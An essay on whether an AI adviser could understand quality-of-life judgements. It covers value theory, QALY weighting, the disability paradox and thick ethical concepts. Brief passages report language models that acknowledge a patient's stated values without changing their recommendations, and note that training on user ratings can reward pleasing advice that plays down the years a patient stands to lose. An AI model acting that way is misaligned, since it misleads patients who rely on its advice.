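# Could a Machine Understand the Quality of a Life?

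## The question and the words it turns on

People judge some lives, and some periods within a life, to be better than others. Doctors and families rely on such judgements when they choose a treatment, health economists try to measure them, and philosophers have disputed since antiquity what makes them true. A newer dispute is whether an artificial agent could understand these judgements or only reproduce them. It draws on value theory (the branch of philosophy that asks what is good and why), the philosophy of mind and machine learning research. Quality of life here means how good a life, or a period of it, is for the person who lives it, rather than how useful it is to others or how admirable it is.

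Suppose a patient has chronic pain. She can live with it for about ten years, or she can have a treatment that would give her good health but fewer years. She describes her situation to a machine, which recommends one of the two and gives reasons. Patients who consult this machine usually accept its advice. Does the machine understand what it is advising them about?

Health economists put nearly the same choice to people in surveys. In *Deriving health state utilities for the numerical pain rating scale*, Dixon, Poole and colleagues (2011) report interviews in which 100 residents of Cardiff compared ten years in imperfect health with shorter periods in full health. On average, the 52 people who considered pain of 7 out of 10 valued ten years of it the same as about 5.7 years in full health. The adviser is also plausible. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for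 Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose and 22% use them for information about treatments.

The case stipulates that patients usually accept the machine's advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a small survey in which 30 of the 63 people who got health information from chatbots followed the advice. In a Gallup poll reported by PBS, only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of such information. The case assumes a more successful machine so that the question of whether it understands stays separate from the question of whether its advice is good.

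According to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, many treatment decisions have no medically superior option, and the right one depends on how the patient weighs the risks and benefits. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 physicians 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two recommendations to choose between. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same recommendation. The team had selected dilemmas in which medical values conflict, so this result doesn't measure how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice, but it does show that informed people can disagree about such choices. The team also ran 12 language models (the programs behind chatbots) through each dilemma ten times. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer on all ten runs for at least half of the dilemmas, and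 the models' answers varied no more on the dilemmas that divided the physicians. This consistency could come from a firm grasp of the dilemmas or from a fixed habit, and counting answers can't show which.

### Three meanings of "qualitative"

Most people would call the patient's choice qualitative, and they could mean any of three things. In the evaluative sense, a difference in quality is a difference between better and worse. An evaluative property makes something good or bad in some respect, such as being cruel, dignified or worth living through. In the phenomenal sense, a quality is what a state is like for whoever is in it, such as the burning of a damaged nerve or the look of red. Sometimes "qualitative" just means the opposite of "quantitative", and a qualitative difference is then a difference in kind that can't be expressed as a number.

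Chronic pain involves all of these, which is probably why people confuse them. The pain is bad for the patient, it feels a certain way, and she may well doubt that "7 out of 10" conveys it. They are easier to separate in other parts of her case.

Suppose surgeons can treat her with either of two techniques that differ only in how often they lead to complications, 2% of operations for one and 5% for the other. The safer technique is better. A surgical technique has no experiences, and the difference can be expressed as a number, so this is a case of evaluation without either of the other two. A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves, will reply that complications matter because they hurt. That may be right, but the technique's being better would then depend on feelings without being a feeling itself.

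The cuff that a nurse wraps round her arm to measure her blood pressure feels tight. She neither minds nor enjoys the tightness, and she can rate it from 0 to 10. Philosophers dispute whether such a rating leaves out something about the feeling, but the strength of the sensation can be put on a scale. Her blood group, finally, is a matter of kind. A clerk may enter type A as 1 and type B as 2, but the digits don't measure anything. She does not feel her blood group, and, transfusions aside, it is neither good nor bad for her.

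For the patient's decision, the claim about numbers has to be stronger than that, namely that no number captures how ten painful years compare with fewer healthy ones. The Cardiff interviews are only partly relevant to this claim. They show that most people can give a number when asked. For pain at level 7, the answers ran from 0.975, which amounts to giving up about a quarter of a year out of ten to be rid of the pain, down to −0.379, on a scale where zero stands for being dead. But the number need not contain people's reasons. Two people could give 0.5 for different reasons, one because they dread the pain and the other because they are indifferent to old age.

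Some quick arguments about machines fail once the senses of the words are distinguished. One says that a machine must miss what is better and worse because it works with numbers, which assumes that better and worse can't be expressed in numbers. Another says that it must miss this because it feels nothing, which assumes that only a creature that feels can grasp value. Both assumptions have serious defenders, but they need arguments of their own.

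### Tracking, understanding and caring

A system tracks value if its outputs vary reliably with how good or bad things are. For example, a bedside alarm could detect pain by measuring a patient's pulse and sweat, and ring when the readings pass a limit. If the limit is well chosen, the alarm will mostly ring when she is in pain and stay silent when she is not. It will also ring when her pulse jumps because she is happy to see her son. The alarm doesn't understand why pain is bad, or even how pain differs from joy.

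Tracking can be much more refined than this. *Patient preference predictors*, which Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014, would estimate what an incapacitated patient would want from facts such as age, gender, education and religion. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the proposal as a statistical model, built from large surveys, that would return a probability for each treatment. The model could be right about many patients while containing nothing about why any of them has those preferences. A later version would tune a language model on the patient's own digital traces. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) objects that people can directly read any evidence of the patient's wishes in those traces, and that without such evidence the output rests at best on correlations in the population, however personal it sounds.

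Understanding value also requires grasping why something is good or bad, and so being able to explain it, apply it to new cases and correct one's own mistakes. The philosopher Alison Hills has given an influential account of moral understanding as a set of abilities, including following someone else's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. A well-informed, indifferent doctor has the corresponding abilities for the patient's case. She can explain how constant pain damages sleep, concentration and friendships. She sees that the balance shifts if the patient needs eight years to finish a book, and when she has misjudged a patient, she works out where she went wrong. But she does not care about the patient's good, and would do the job just as well for the pay alone.

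Philosophers dispute whether this doctor is fully possible. Some would say that a person who remains wholly unmoved by another's pain has missed part of what makes it bad. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She also argues that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. Hills and Sliwa are both writing about right and wrong, and their accounts may not fit the related question of how good a life is for the person living it.

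Caring about value means being moved to act by something's being good or bad. A devoted nurse cares in this sense when he comes back after his shift to see whether a patient's new pillow helped, though nobody is checking and nobody will thank him. He may explain the patient's situation less well than the doctor, and he may misjudge how much pain she is in. A person can therefore care a great deal about value while tracking it badly, so caring is not a final stage reached through tracking and understanding.

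*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that people and language models declared on a questionnaire with the choices they made in realistic scenarios, and found only a weak correspondence in both groups. Declared values might have little influence on choices, or questionnaires might be a poor way to find out what anyone values.

### Language models, internal representations and reward

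At present, the obvious candidate for the patient's adviser is a chatbot that runs on a language model. A language model is a program that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. It calculates these probabilities using a great many adjustable numbers. During training, the program makes predictions about real text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of writing. To produce an answer, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "chronic pain makes it hard to", a trained model will give "sleep" a high probability and "evaporate" a very low one, although no programmer wrote a rule about pain and sleep.

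As it runs, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. An *internal representation* is a pattern in these activations that carries information about something and that the model uses to produce its behaviour. A pattern carrying information that the rest of the model ignores is not an internal representation.

*Value Entanglement* (2026) illustrates how researchers look for such a direction. They recorded the models' average activity for descriptions of virtuous actions and for descriptions of harmful ones, then subtracted the second average from the first. If the activity consisted of only two numbers, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give a difference of (2, 0), so the first number would track moral value and the second would be irrelevant to it. The researchers did the same with grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and with expensive and cheap objects.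 To test whether the models use these directions, they also removed them from the activity and observed how the models' behaviour changed. In many models, the moral, grammatical and economic directions overlapped more than they should. A good deed and a good sentence are good in different ways, so a system that confuses the two represents each imprecisely at best.

Reward is a term from *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a system produces an output, receives a number (the reward) and changes so that outputs with higher numbers become more frequent. For chatbots, the number is often based on people's ratings. If raters prefer an answer that works through the patient's options to one that tells her to ask someone else, training makes answers like the first more likely. Reward in this sense is a quantity in a calculation, and the procedure does not require the system to enjoy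 it, even though the everyday word suggests something pleasant.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values are not separate in language models. It reasons that selection favours answers likely to satisfy users, and that such answers must typically be both factually correct and good by human standards. The step from satisfying to good is weak, because the patient might be very pleased with advice that plays down the years she stands to lose.

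### Three questions

The dispute about the patient's adviser depends on three questions. One is whether understanding value requires feeling or caring. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have, and attributes only the first to language models. That leaves open which kind the patient needs. A machine that has never felt pain may be missing something, as Mary, the colour scientist in a famous thought experiment who has never seen red, seems to be missing something about red. But the doctor may never have had chronic pain either, and patients do not usually ask whether their doctors have had the condition they are treating.

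Another question is what an adviser would have to represent to understand the patient's choice. A single score for each option might be enough, or the adviser might need the reasons behind the score, the different kinds of good at stake, and the weight this patient gives each of them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites Mitchell and Krakauer's account of understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal mental models of things in the world or of oneself. By that standard, the adviser would need some model of how pain affects a life, not just a record of which words tend to occur near "pain".

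The remaining question is whether competence is evidence of understanding. Navigational competence is the ability to reach good outcomes and avoid bad ones in some domain, whether or not the agent understands why they are good or bad. The adviser is stipulated to have this competence. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu 2026) shows why fluent answers alone are poor evidence even of competence, since acknowledging a patient's values is evidently different from acting on them. Basu added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life" to two case descriptions and asked four language models for a recommendation. Every response to such a statement acknowledged the patient's values, but the models' ratings of how aggressive their own recommendations were changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. The study was a pilot with one run per condition,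 and some of the statements gave no reason to expect a shift on that scale, so the averages may understate how responsive the models were.

Several researchers want tests that assess more than the verdict a machine reaches. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not properly assess moral reasoning. *BACH-V* (2026) divides the understanding of human values into interpreting a value in the abstract, recognising it in concrete cases and acting on it. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a paper in *Nature*, distinguishes moral performance (producing appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations). "You can perform well but not understand," he told UAB Reporter (2026). He and his co-authors propose unfamiliar test questions in which the examiner varies both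 relevant and irrelevant details. For example, the patient's adviser should not change its recommendation because of the day of the week, but it should at least reconsider on learning that the patient hopes to see a grandchild grow up.

An adviser that passed would have shown more than the pain alarm could. But passing is still a performance, and a critic can ask whether getting every answer right, by whatever means, is the same as understanding any of them. John Searle raised this question with his Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for answering questions in a language he does not know.

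## What quality of life is and how it is measured

Whether the patient's adviser understands her choice, or only follows rules like the man in Searle's room, depends partly on what there is to understand. Someone who tells her that eight good years would be better for her than ten painful ones is making a claim about her *well-being*, which philosophers use to mean what is ultimately good for a person, not just useful for getting something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers now usually divide theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* credits this division to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and proposes a broader classification. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed another approach, based on what people are able to do and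 be. The information a machine would need about the patient depends on which of these accounts it applied.

### What makes a life go well

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In *Theories of Well-being*, Crisp (2016) finds this view in Plato's *Protagoras*. To apply it, the adviser would have to predict how pleasant or unpleasant each part of the patient's remaining life would be, and for how long, including her pain, her dread before appointments and her enjoyment of her son's visits. The adviser would not need to know whether her son visits her out of love or in the hope of inheriting her house, unless she is going to find out.

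Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, makes this indifference to the facts hard to accept. A person floats in a tank while the machine stimulates her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. If she gets more pleasure this way than in ordinary life, a hedonist has to conclude that she is better off in the tank. Many people would refuse to get in, which Nozick took as a sign that they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Hedonists reply that people may refuse because they fear a breakdown or are attached to the life they know, and that wanting something doesn't make it good for you. This reply weakens the refusal as evidence, but if a drug could give the patient ten years of blissful dreams about her son, a hedonist adviser would still have to recommend it, even if she would much rather see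 him.

A desire theorist would side with the patient here. On the standard version of the theory, her life goes better when the things she wants actually happen, whether or not she feels satisfied or even hears about them, so dreaming of a visit would not fulfill her desire for one. The adviser would have to know what she wants, how strongly she wants it, and what will happen. A patient preference predictor could estimate her wishes but not whether they will come true.

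The theory has difficulty with people who have learned to want little. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns reports Sen's argument that we should not accept a view of well-being on which the contented slave or the oppressed housewife is leading a good life. Similarly, after enough years in pain the patient may have stopped wanting to walk in the hills, and an adviser that counted her unfulfilled desires would conclude that the pain had become less bad for her. Desire theorists often respond by counting only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and free from pressure. The adviser would then have to work out what the patient would want in circumstances she has never been in. Somebody would also have to decide which influences on her count as pressure, which is hard without some prior view of what is good for her.

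The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* gives a more general objection to desire theories. People want friendship because it is valuable, so desire theorists seem to have the explanation backwards when they say friendship is valuable because people want it. If the objection is right, a machine with a perfect record of the patient's desires would have good evidence about what is good for her, but it would not know what makes those things good.

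Objective list theorists avoid this objection because they think some things improve a life even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. The Happier Lives Institute gives success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health as classic items. An adviser would need to know what is on the list, how important each item is relative to the others, and how much of each the patient has. Nobody has settled the list, but once somebody does, this may be the easiest account to automate, because the adviser could find many of the facts about the patient in ordinary records.

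Suppose the patient uses her extra years to learn a great deal about the history of her town, but she doesn't enjoy the knowledge and wouldn't miss it. An objective list theorist has to hold that her life has gone better in one respect. That seems odd if the question is how good her life is *for her*, so some philosophers count a listed good only when the person responds to it favourably. On this amended theory, the adviser does need to know about her attitudes.

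Philosophers also disagree about which responses count toward quality of life. Lorraine Besser argues that when people with Alzheimer's disease or in minimally conscious states engage with something they find interesting, this is good for them, even if it brings no pleasure and reflects no agency. *Do All Interesting Experiences Add to the Quality of Life?* calls this an important contribution but questions whether an interesting experience can be good for such a patient without a positive resonance. An adviser that followed Besser would have to detect interest separately from pleasure in people who may be unable to report either.

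Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach focuses on people's opportunities. *The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines capabilities as the things people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling. Functionings are the capabilities that people have realised. Resources alone don't determine what someone can do, and Robeyns notes that a disabled person needs more and different resources than an able-bodied one. Two people with the same wheelchair have very different opportunities if one lives on the third floor of a building without a lift. The adviser would therefore need to know what the patient could do as well as what she does, and what she could do depends on her home, money and town as much as on her body.

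The capability approach helps with adapted desires. A woman who no longer wants to leave the house still lacks the opportunity to leave it, however content she is. The approach helps less with goods that a person doesn't care about. If the treatment restored the patient's ability to travel, but she had never wanted to travel and never would, her life might not be noticeably better for her. A defender can answer that freedom matters even when nobody uses it, but this is more convincing as a claim about what society owes her than about how well her life is going. Philosophers generally treat the approach as a flexible framework rather than a precise theory of well-being, as Robeyns and Byskov point out, so somebody would still have to choose which capabilities to programme into the machine and how to weigh them. Nussbaum has proposed a list of central capabilities, while Sen has declined to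 fix one list for all purposes.

In ordinary cases these accounts agree. Chronic pain feels bad, people want to be rid of it, nearly every list of what makes a life good includes health, and pain restricts what a person can do. This agreement is probably why health economists have been able to measure quality of life without first deciding what it is.

### Turning quality into a number

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use, has to compare drugs for migraine with drugs for cancer. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains how. Patients rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. A *value set* converts each pattern of answers into a weight, on a scale where 0 means being dead and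 1 means perfect health. Analysts multiply the weight by the number of years a patient spends in that state of health to get the number of *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. NICE then looks at a new treatment's cost for each extra QALY.

The weights come from people's answers to hypothetical questions. *A new method for valuing health* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual ways of asking. One is the *time trade-off*, the method used in the Cardiff interviews. Suppose the patient considers ten years with her pain and seven years in full health equally good. If each year in full health counts as 1, the ten years with pain count as 7 in total, so each of them counts as 0.7.

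In the *standard gamble*, she compares living with the pain for certain with a gamble that gives her full health with probability *p* and immediate death with probability 1 − *p*. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, the weight is again 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. But if she is terrified of dying on the operating table, she might refuse any gamble with less than a 90% chance of success. Her weight would then be 0.9, although her pain is the same. In the time trade-off, a person who cares little about the distant future will readily give up her last years, which lowers the weight for a reason unrelated to the pain.

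On a *rating scale*, respondents simply mark a point on a line between two end points. The version that accompanies the EQ-5D runs from 0, the worst health the respondent can imagine, to 100, the best. It is quick, and respondents don't have to contemplate their own deaths. But they also don't have to give anything up, so a mark at 70 is no evidence that the patient would exchange ten years in pain for seven healthy ones. Devlin and colleagues note that the values of health states differ considerably between methods, so a weight of 0.7 is always relative to the method used to obtain it.

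The patient can now compare her options by multiplying years by weights. Ten years in pain at 0.7 come to 7.0 QALYs. If the treatment would give her eight years at 0.9, those come to 7.2, so the treatment is slightly better. The options tie when the weight for life in pain is 0.72, so a patient who minded the pain a little less, and put the weight at 0.75, should refuse the treatment. An adviser that used the Cardiff average of about 0.57 would calculate a large benefit from the treatment and recommend it, which would be wrong for everyone whose own weight was above 0.72.

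The multiplication also assumes that each year in a given state counts the same, however many there are. A patient who needs eight years to finish her book has good reason to care more about the eighth year than the ninth, and a constant weight can't express this. Some philosophers even doubt that finishing a book and being free from pain can be measured on a common scale.

### The United Kingdom's weights

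In the current version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, each of the five dimensions has five levels of severity, which gives 5⁵, or 3,125, possible health states. That is too many to ask about in interviews, so for *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) and their team chose 102 states and interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 adults, most of them by video call. Each person valued ten states by time trade-off, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a plain-language summary from ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research. That is an average of about 118 answers per state. The team left out the answers that participants said they would reconsider, then fitted a statistical model to estimate values for the more than 3,000 states that nobody in the study had valued.

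The worst state, with the most severe problems in every dimension, has a value of −0.567. A value below zero means that the valuers, on average, considered the state worse than being dead. The ordinary time trade-off can't produce such a value, because no period in full health is shorter than zero years. For these states, interviewers therefore add healthy years at the start. The respondent compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state with *x* healthy years followed by death. If she is indifferent between the two, the value of the state is (*x* − 10) / 10. A value of −0.567 corresponds to an *x* of about 4.3, which means that she would give up nearly six healthy years to avoid ten years in the worst state.

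People differ a great deal about which states of health, if any, are worse than being dead. When Devlin and colleagues interviewed 76 people in the south of England and gave them time to reflect on their answers, almost a quarter indicated that none of the states on the questionnaire was. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied the new weights to the answers of 7,169 adults in a national health survey. The average was 0.891. Among people with a long-standing illness that limited them, it was 0.686, close to the 0.7 in the patient's calculation. About 1.2% of people scored below zero. A negative value doesn't show that people living in that state would rather be dead, because they only ticked boxes to describe their health, and other people judged such health to be worse than death.

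The choice of value set changes the result, most of all for people in very poor health. In *Valuing health-related quality of life*, Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017) built an earlier set for England from 996 interviews. Its lowest value was −0.285, and only 5.1% of states fell below zero, compared with over a third in the set from the 1990s. Cheng and colleagues scored the same answers with this set and the new one. Among people who called their own health very bad, the average was 0.313 with the earlier set and 0.243 with the new one. Cheng and colleagues add that these differences don't show which set is more accurate, because there is no external standard to check them against.

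NICE has used the new value set in its standard analyses since 27 August 2026. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 earlier decisions using the new weights, which are higher in almost all cases and rise most for severe states. Suppose a drug moves patients from a state worth 0.4 to a state worth 0.8, and the new weights for these states are 0.6 and 0.85. The drug used to gain 0.4 QALYs a year and now gains 0.25, but keeping someone alive for a year in the worse state used to gain 0.4 and now gains 0.6. The real decisions followed this pattern, with QALY gains from cancer drugs rising by an average of 12.5% and gains from non-cancer drugs that improve life without extending it falling by 37.5%. NICE acknowledges that people with certain chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, though it considers the new weights a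 more accurate picture of what the public cares about.

What the public cares about depends on the question. The Office of Health Economics' *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that people who value states of health are thinking about their own lives. The weights in the new value set tend to favour treatments that extend life. But when researchers ask how a health service should spend its money at the end of life, many people favour improving patients' quality of life over extending it. The Office does not see a contradiction here, since a person can want one thing for herself and another as a general policy. Still, a machine adviser trained on one kind of answer may not have learned the other.

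### When the valuer has the condition

Most people who supply the weights have never experienced the states they value. Devlin and colleagues observe that respondents have to imagine unfamiliar states quickly, from brief, abstract descriptions. They also think that respondents largely construct their preferences during the interview.

An alternative is to ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. Social scientists use such ratings widely, and some now ask language models to predict them. Unlike a QALY weight, a rating of *life satisfaction* covers the person's whole life, including her marriage and her work, and not just her health. She also applies her own standards and doesn't have to compare her life with full health or with death. The two measures can therefore give different results without anyone having made a mistake. The patient could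 rate her life 8 out of 10 because of her son and her book, and still give up three years in ten to be rid of the pain.

People with severe impairments often rate their lives highly. The Independent Living Institute, a disability organisation, has collected studies that show this. In one, from 1994, fewer than a third of the quadriplegic people who used ventilators expressed dissatisfaction with their lives. In another, from 1990, patients in rehabilitation after spinal cord injuries rated themselves about as depressed as the general population, but hospital staff consistently thought they were more depressed than that. The staff saw these patients regularly, so familiarity with a condition in other people may not be enough to judge what it is like to live with.

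In *The disability paradox*, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) named the phenomenon and asked why many people with serious and persistent disabilities report a good or excellent quality of life when most outside observers think their daily existence undesirable. They interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities reported an excellent or good quality of life. This contradicts the assumption that such lives must go badly. But nearly half of this group did not report a good or excellent quality of life, so the paradox does not show that disability makes no difference.

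A similar gap appears when researchers ask for health weights rather than general ratings. *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?* (Elliott and Tsuchiya, 2022) reviews earlier work and reports that people typically give their own health state a higher weight than members of the public who imagine it. The size and even the direction of the difference can vary with the health problem, how researchers recruit people and how they ask for the weights.

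One explanation for the gap is that patients have adapted by lowering their standards, much as Sen's contented slave has, so their high ratings conceal a real loss. Another is that people without the condition misjudge it because they have not lived with it. A healthy person who tries to imagine paralysis is likely to imagine becoming paralysed, with its shock and grief, and to overlook the years of ordinary life that follow. The ventilator study fits either explanation. The same list mentions evidence that satisfaction is higher among people who have had longer to adjust, but this also fits either one, because over time a person can both lower her standards and discover that her first fears were exaggerated.

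Elliott and Tsuchiya tried to separate the effects of better information from those of different preferences. They reasoned that a person with severe depression may know more than others about depression but has no special knowledge of pain, so if she also values pain differently, her preferences must differ. They analysed choices between imaginary lives from an online survey of 802 people, and compared respondents who reported serious problems with similar respondents who didn't. People with serious anxiety or depression gave lower values to states that involved pain, which Elliott and Tsuchiya take as a sign of different preferences. This inference is not secure because, as they acknowledge, people with one serious problem may be more likely to have others, so some of the depressed respondents may have known about pain from experience.

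The distinction matters for deciding whose answers to use. If patients are merely better informed, the case for relying on them is strong. If they also have different preferences, using only their answers gives some people's preferences priority over others'. A Swedish agency has recommended using valuations by people who have the condition, but NICE and many similar bodies use the general public's, usually on the ground that taxpayers should have a say in how their money is spent. That argument is about fairness and doesn't imply that the public knows best how good a patient's life is.

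*Disabled But Not Despairing* (The Dish, 2014) quotes the sociologist Tom Shakespeare's more detailed account of what goes on in the minds of disabled people. He uses *adaptation* to mean finding another way to do something, such as wheeling to a place instead of walking there. *Coping* means gradually changing one's expectations, so that someone who used to want to go ten miles is satisfied with half a mile. *Accommodation* means learning to value other things.

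The first of these does not seem to be a distortion, since someone who uses a wheelchair to get to the shops still gets there. Coping is harder to classify, and the accounts of well-being disagree about it. If the person enjoys walking half a mile as much as she used to enjoy walking ten, a hedonist has to conclude that she has lost nothing in this respect. A desire theorist will ask whether she would still be content with half a mile if she were fully informed and had a real choice. A defender of the capability approach will say that she has lost the opportunity to walk the other nine and a half miles, whatever she feels about it. The accounts disagree further about accommodation, because someone who has exchanged hill walking for friendships may have more of the things on an objective list than she had before.

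So collecting more ratings can't settle the dispute about whose view is distorted. That depends on what the ratings are supposed to measure, which also affects what a machine learns from them. The patient's adviser could store all 3,125 weights and have an accurate summary of how 1,200 adults traded imaginary years in 2023. It could rank any two states on the questionnaire faster than any doctor. But suppose a man on a ventilator tells the adviser that his life is good, while the stored weight for his state is very low. A hedonist would raise the weight if he is as happy as he claims, while a defender of the capability approach might leave it where it is and ask what he is still unable to do. The table wouldn't help the adviser, or a person who knew only the table, choose between these responses.

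## Whether value can be recognised without a rule for it

People rarely use explicit weights to judge that one thing is better than another, and they often can't say what rule they followed, if any. Robert Pirsig built a philosophy on this in *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (1974), a fictionalised autobiography. Its main character, who teaches writing at a college in Montana, asks his students what quality in thought and writing is. Neither they nor he can define it, so he reads out two student essays, one rambling and one very good, and asks for a show of hands. Two students prefer the first and 28 the second. He tells them that whatever made most of them vote for the second essay is what he means by Quality, so they already know what it is.

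He concludes that people recognise Quality without reasoning, and that nobody can define it, because definitions come from formal reasoning. He keeps the textbook rules of composition, but only as techniques for producing Quality, which students can recognise without the rules. Later in the book he makes a much larger claim, which no show of hands could support, that Quality comes before both minds and the things they perceive.

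If 30 students voted by tossing coins, a split as uneven as the one in Pirsig's class would come up less than once in a million classes. His students were therefore responding to something, and they didn't need a definition to do it, but that something may have been grammar or the teacher's tone of voice as he read. The teacher had also picked two essays that were far apart in quality. The physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study, who often split over clinical dilemmas, had much closer options to compare.

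Quality may still have a definition, even if people can recognise it without one. Most English speakers hear at once that "big red bus" is right and "red big bus" is wrong. Few can state the rule for adjective order, yet grammarians have written it down. Perhaps someone could do the same for quality. This matters for machines because a programmer can only write a rule that somebody can state. But developers can also train a chatbot without a stated rule, using votes much like Pirsig's, in which raters pick the better of two answers.

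### Words that describe and evaluate at once

"Good" applies to essays, knives and surgeons, so calling something good conveys very little about what it is like. If the patient with chronic pain says that a doctor treated her badly, we learn little more than that she disapproves. If she says that the doctor was cruel, we also learn that somebody suffered and that the doctor either wanted this or didn't care. "Cruel" and "dignified" express thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985. He characterised thick concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and its being cruel is often a reason not to do it.

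Some philosophers think that a thick concept combines a description with an evaluation. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* attributes a version of this view to Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare, for whom "This is cruel" means roughly that the act has certain purely descriptive features and that the speaker disapproves of it because of them. Philosophers who think the two parts can be separated are called *separabilists*. Hare conceded that English rarely has a neutral word for the descriptive part alone. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains that he thought a speaker could use a word like "rude" just to describe, by saying it in a certain tone of voice or putting it in scare quotes.

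If Hare was right, an engineer could program a machine to recognise cruelty by listing the descriptive features that make an act cruel. The machine would sort acts correctly, and people could supply the disapproval.

### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell argued in 1981 that this separation probably can't be made to work. His question was whether, for every value concept, we can find a feature that exists "independently of anyone's value experience being as it is". His argument has become known as the disentangling argument. Applied to "cruel", it runs as follows:

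1. If "cruel" consists of a description plus disapproval, then someone could learn to pick out exactly the acts that competent speakers call cruel by learning the description alone, without grasping why those speakers disapprove.
2. Nobody could learn to do this.
3. Therefore, "cruel" does not consist of a description plus disapproval.

The first premise assumes that the description alone determines which acts a term applies to. If disapproval is only a tag that speakers attach to acts with features A, B and C, then a person can ignore the tag and look for the features.

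To support the second premise, McDowell imagined an outsider to a community with its own conception of some virtue, such as chastity. The outsider records which acts people call chaste and everything about those acts that she can describe without evaluating them. But she doesn't understand the sexual morality behind the word, and can't even imagine accepting it. McDowell's followers think that if someone then behaved in a way she had never seen before, she would have no reliable way of telling whether the insiders would call it chaste. Real anthropologists learn such words, but Williams thought that they have to "grasp imaginatively" what the insiders care about, so they don't remain outsiders in McDowell's sense.

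Many philosophers attribute her failure to *shapelessness*, the idea that the acts covered by an evaluative concept have nothing in common that anyone could describe without evaluating. It is cruel to lock a child in a dark cupboard, to read a friend's diary aloud at a party, and to let a dying man believe that his daughter is coming when she isn't. These acts involve different movements, victims and harms. "Causing suffering" covers all of them, but it also covers setting a broken leg. "Causing needless suffering" excludes setting the leg, but deciding what is needless requires judging what is worth suffering for.

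In *Thick Evaluation*, Kirchin (2017) shows how new details can keep changing whether an act is kind. Refusing to share chocolate with a small child who badly wants some might be cruel, but it is kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings and she needs comfort, it may be kinder to share after all. There is no obvious point at which such details run out. A list of every type of kind act so far would therefore only summarise past cases, and the next case could have a feature that the list leaves out, which Kirchin calls *outrunning*.

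McDowell took the underlying idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* traces that discussion through McDowell's argument. Wittgenstein described a pupil who learns to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly, but after 1,000 writes 1,004 and 1,008 and thinks he is going on in the same way. Any finite set of examples fits more than one continuation. People who continue the series as we do share our sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and McDowell thought people who share an evaluative concept have something similar in common.

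### A pattern that nobody can state

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They describe someone who learns that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right, then learns that many more people died as a result and judges it wrong again. The case is very like Kirchin's chocolate example, but it suggests the opposite lesson. Each piece of descriptive information moves her verdict in an intelligible direction, as if she were working something out from the facts.

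Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the following argument. People learn a concept such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then apply it correctly to acts they have never encountered. This success would be a mystery if those acts had nothing in common with the examples. The best explanation is that there is a pattern, and that learners have picked it up even if it is too complicated for them to state.

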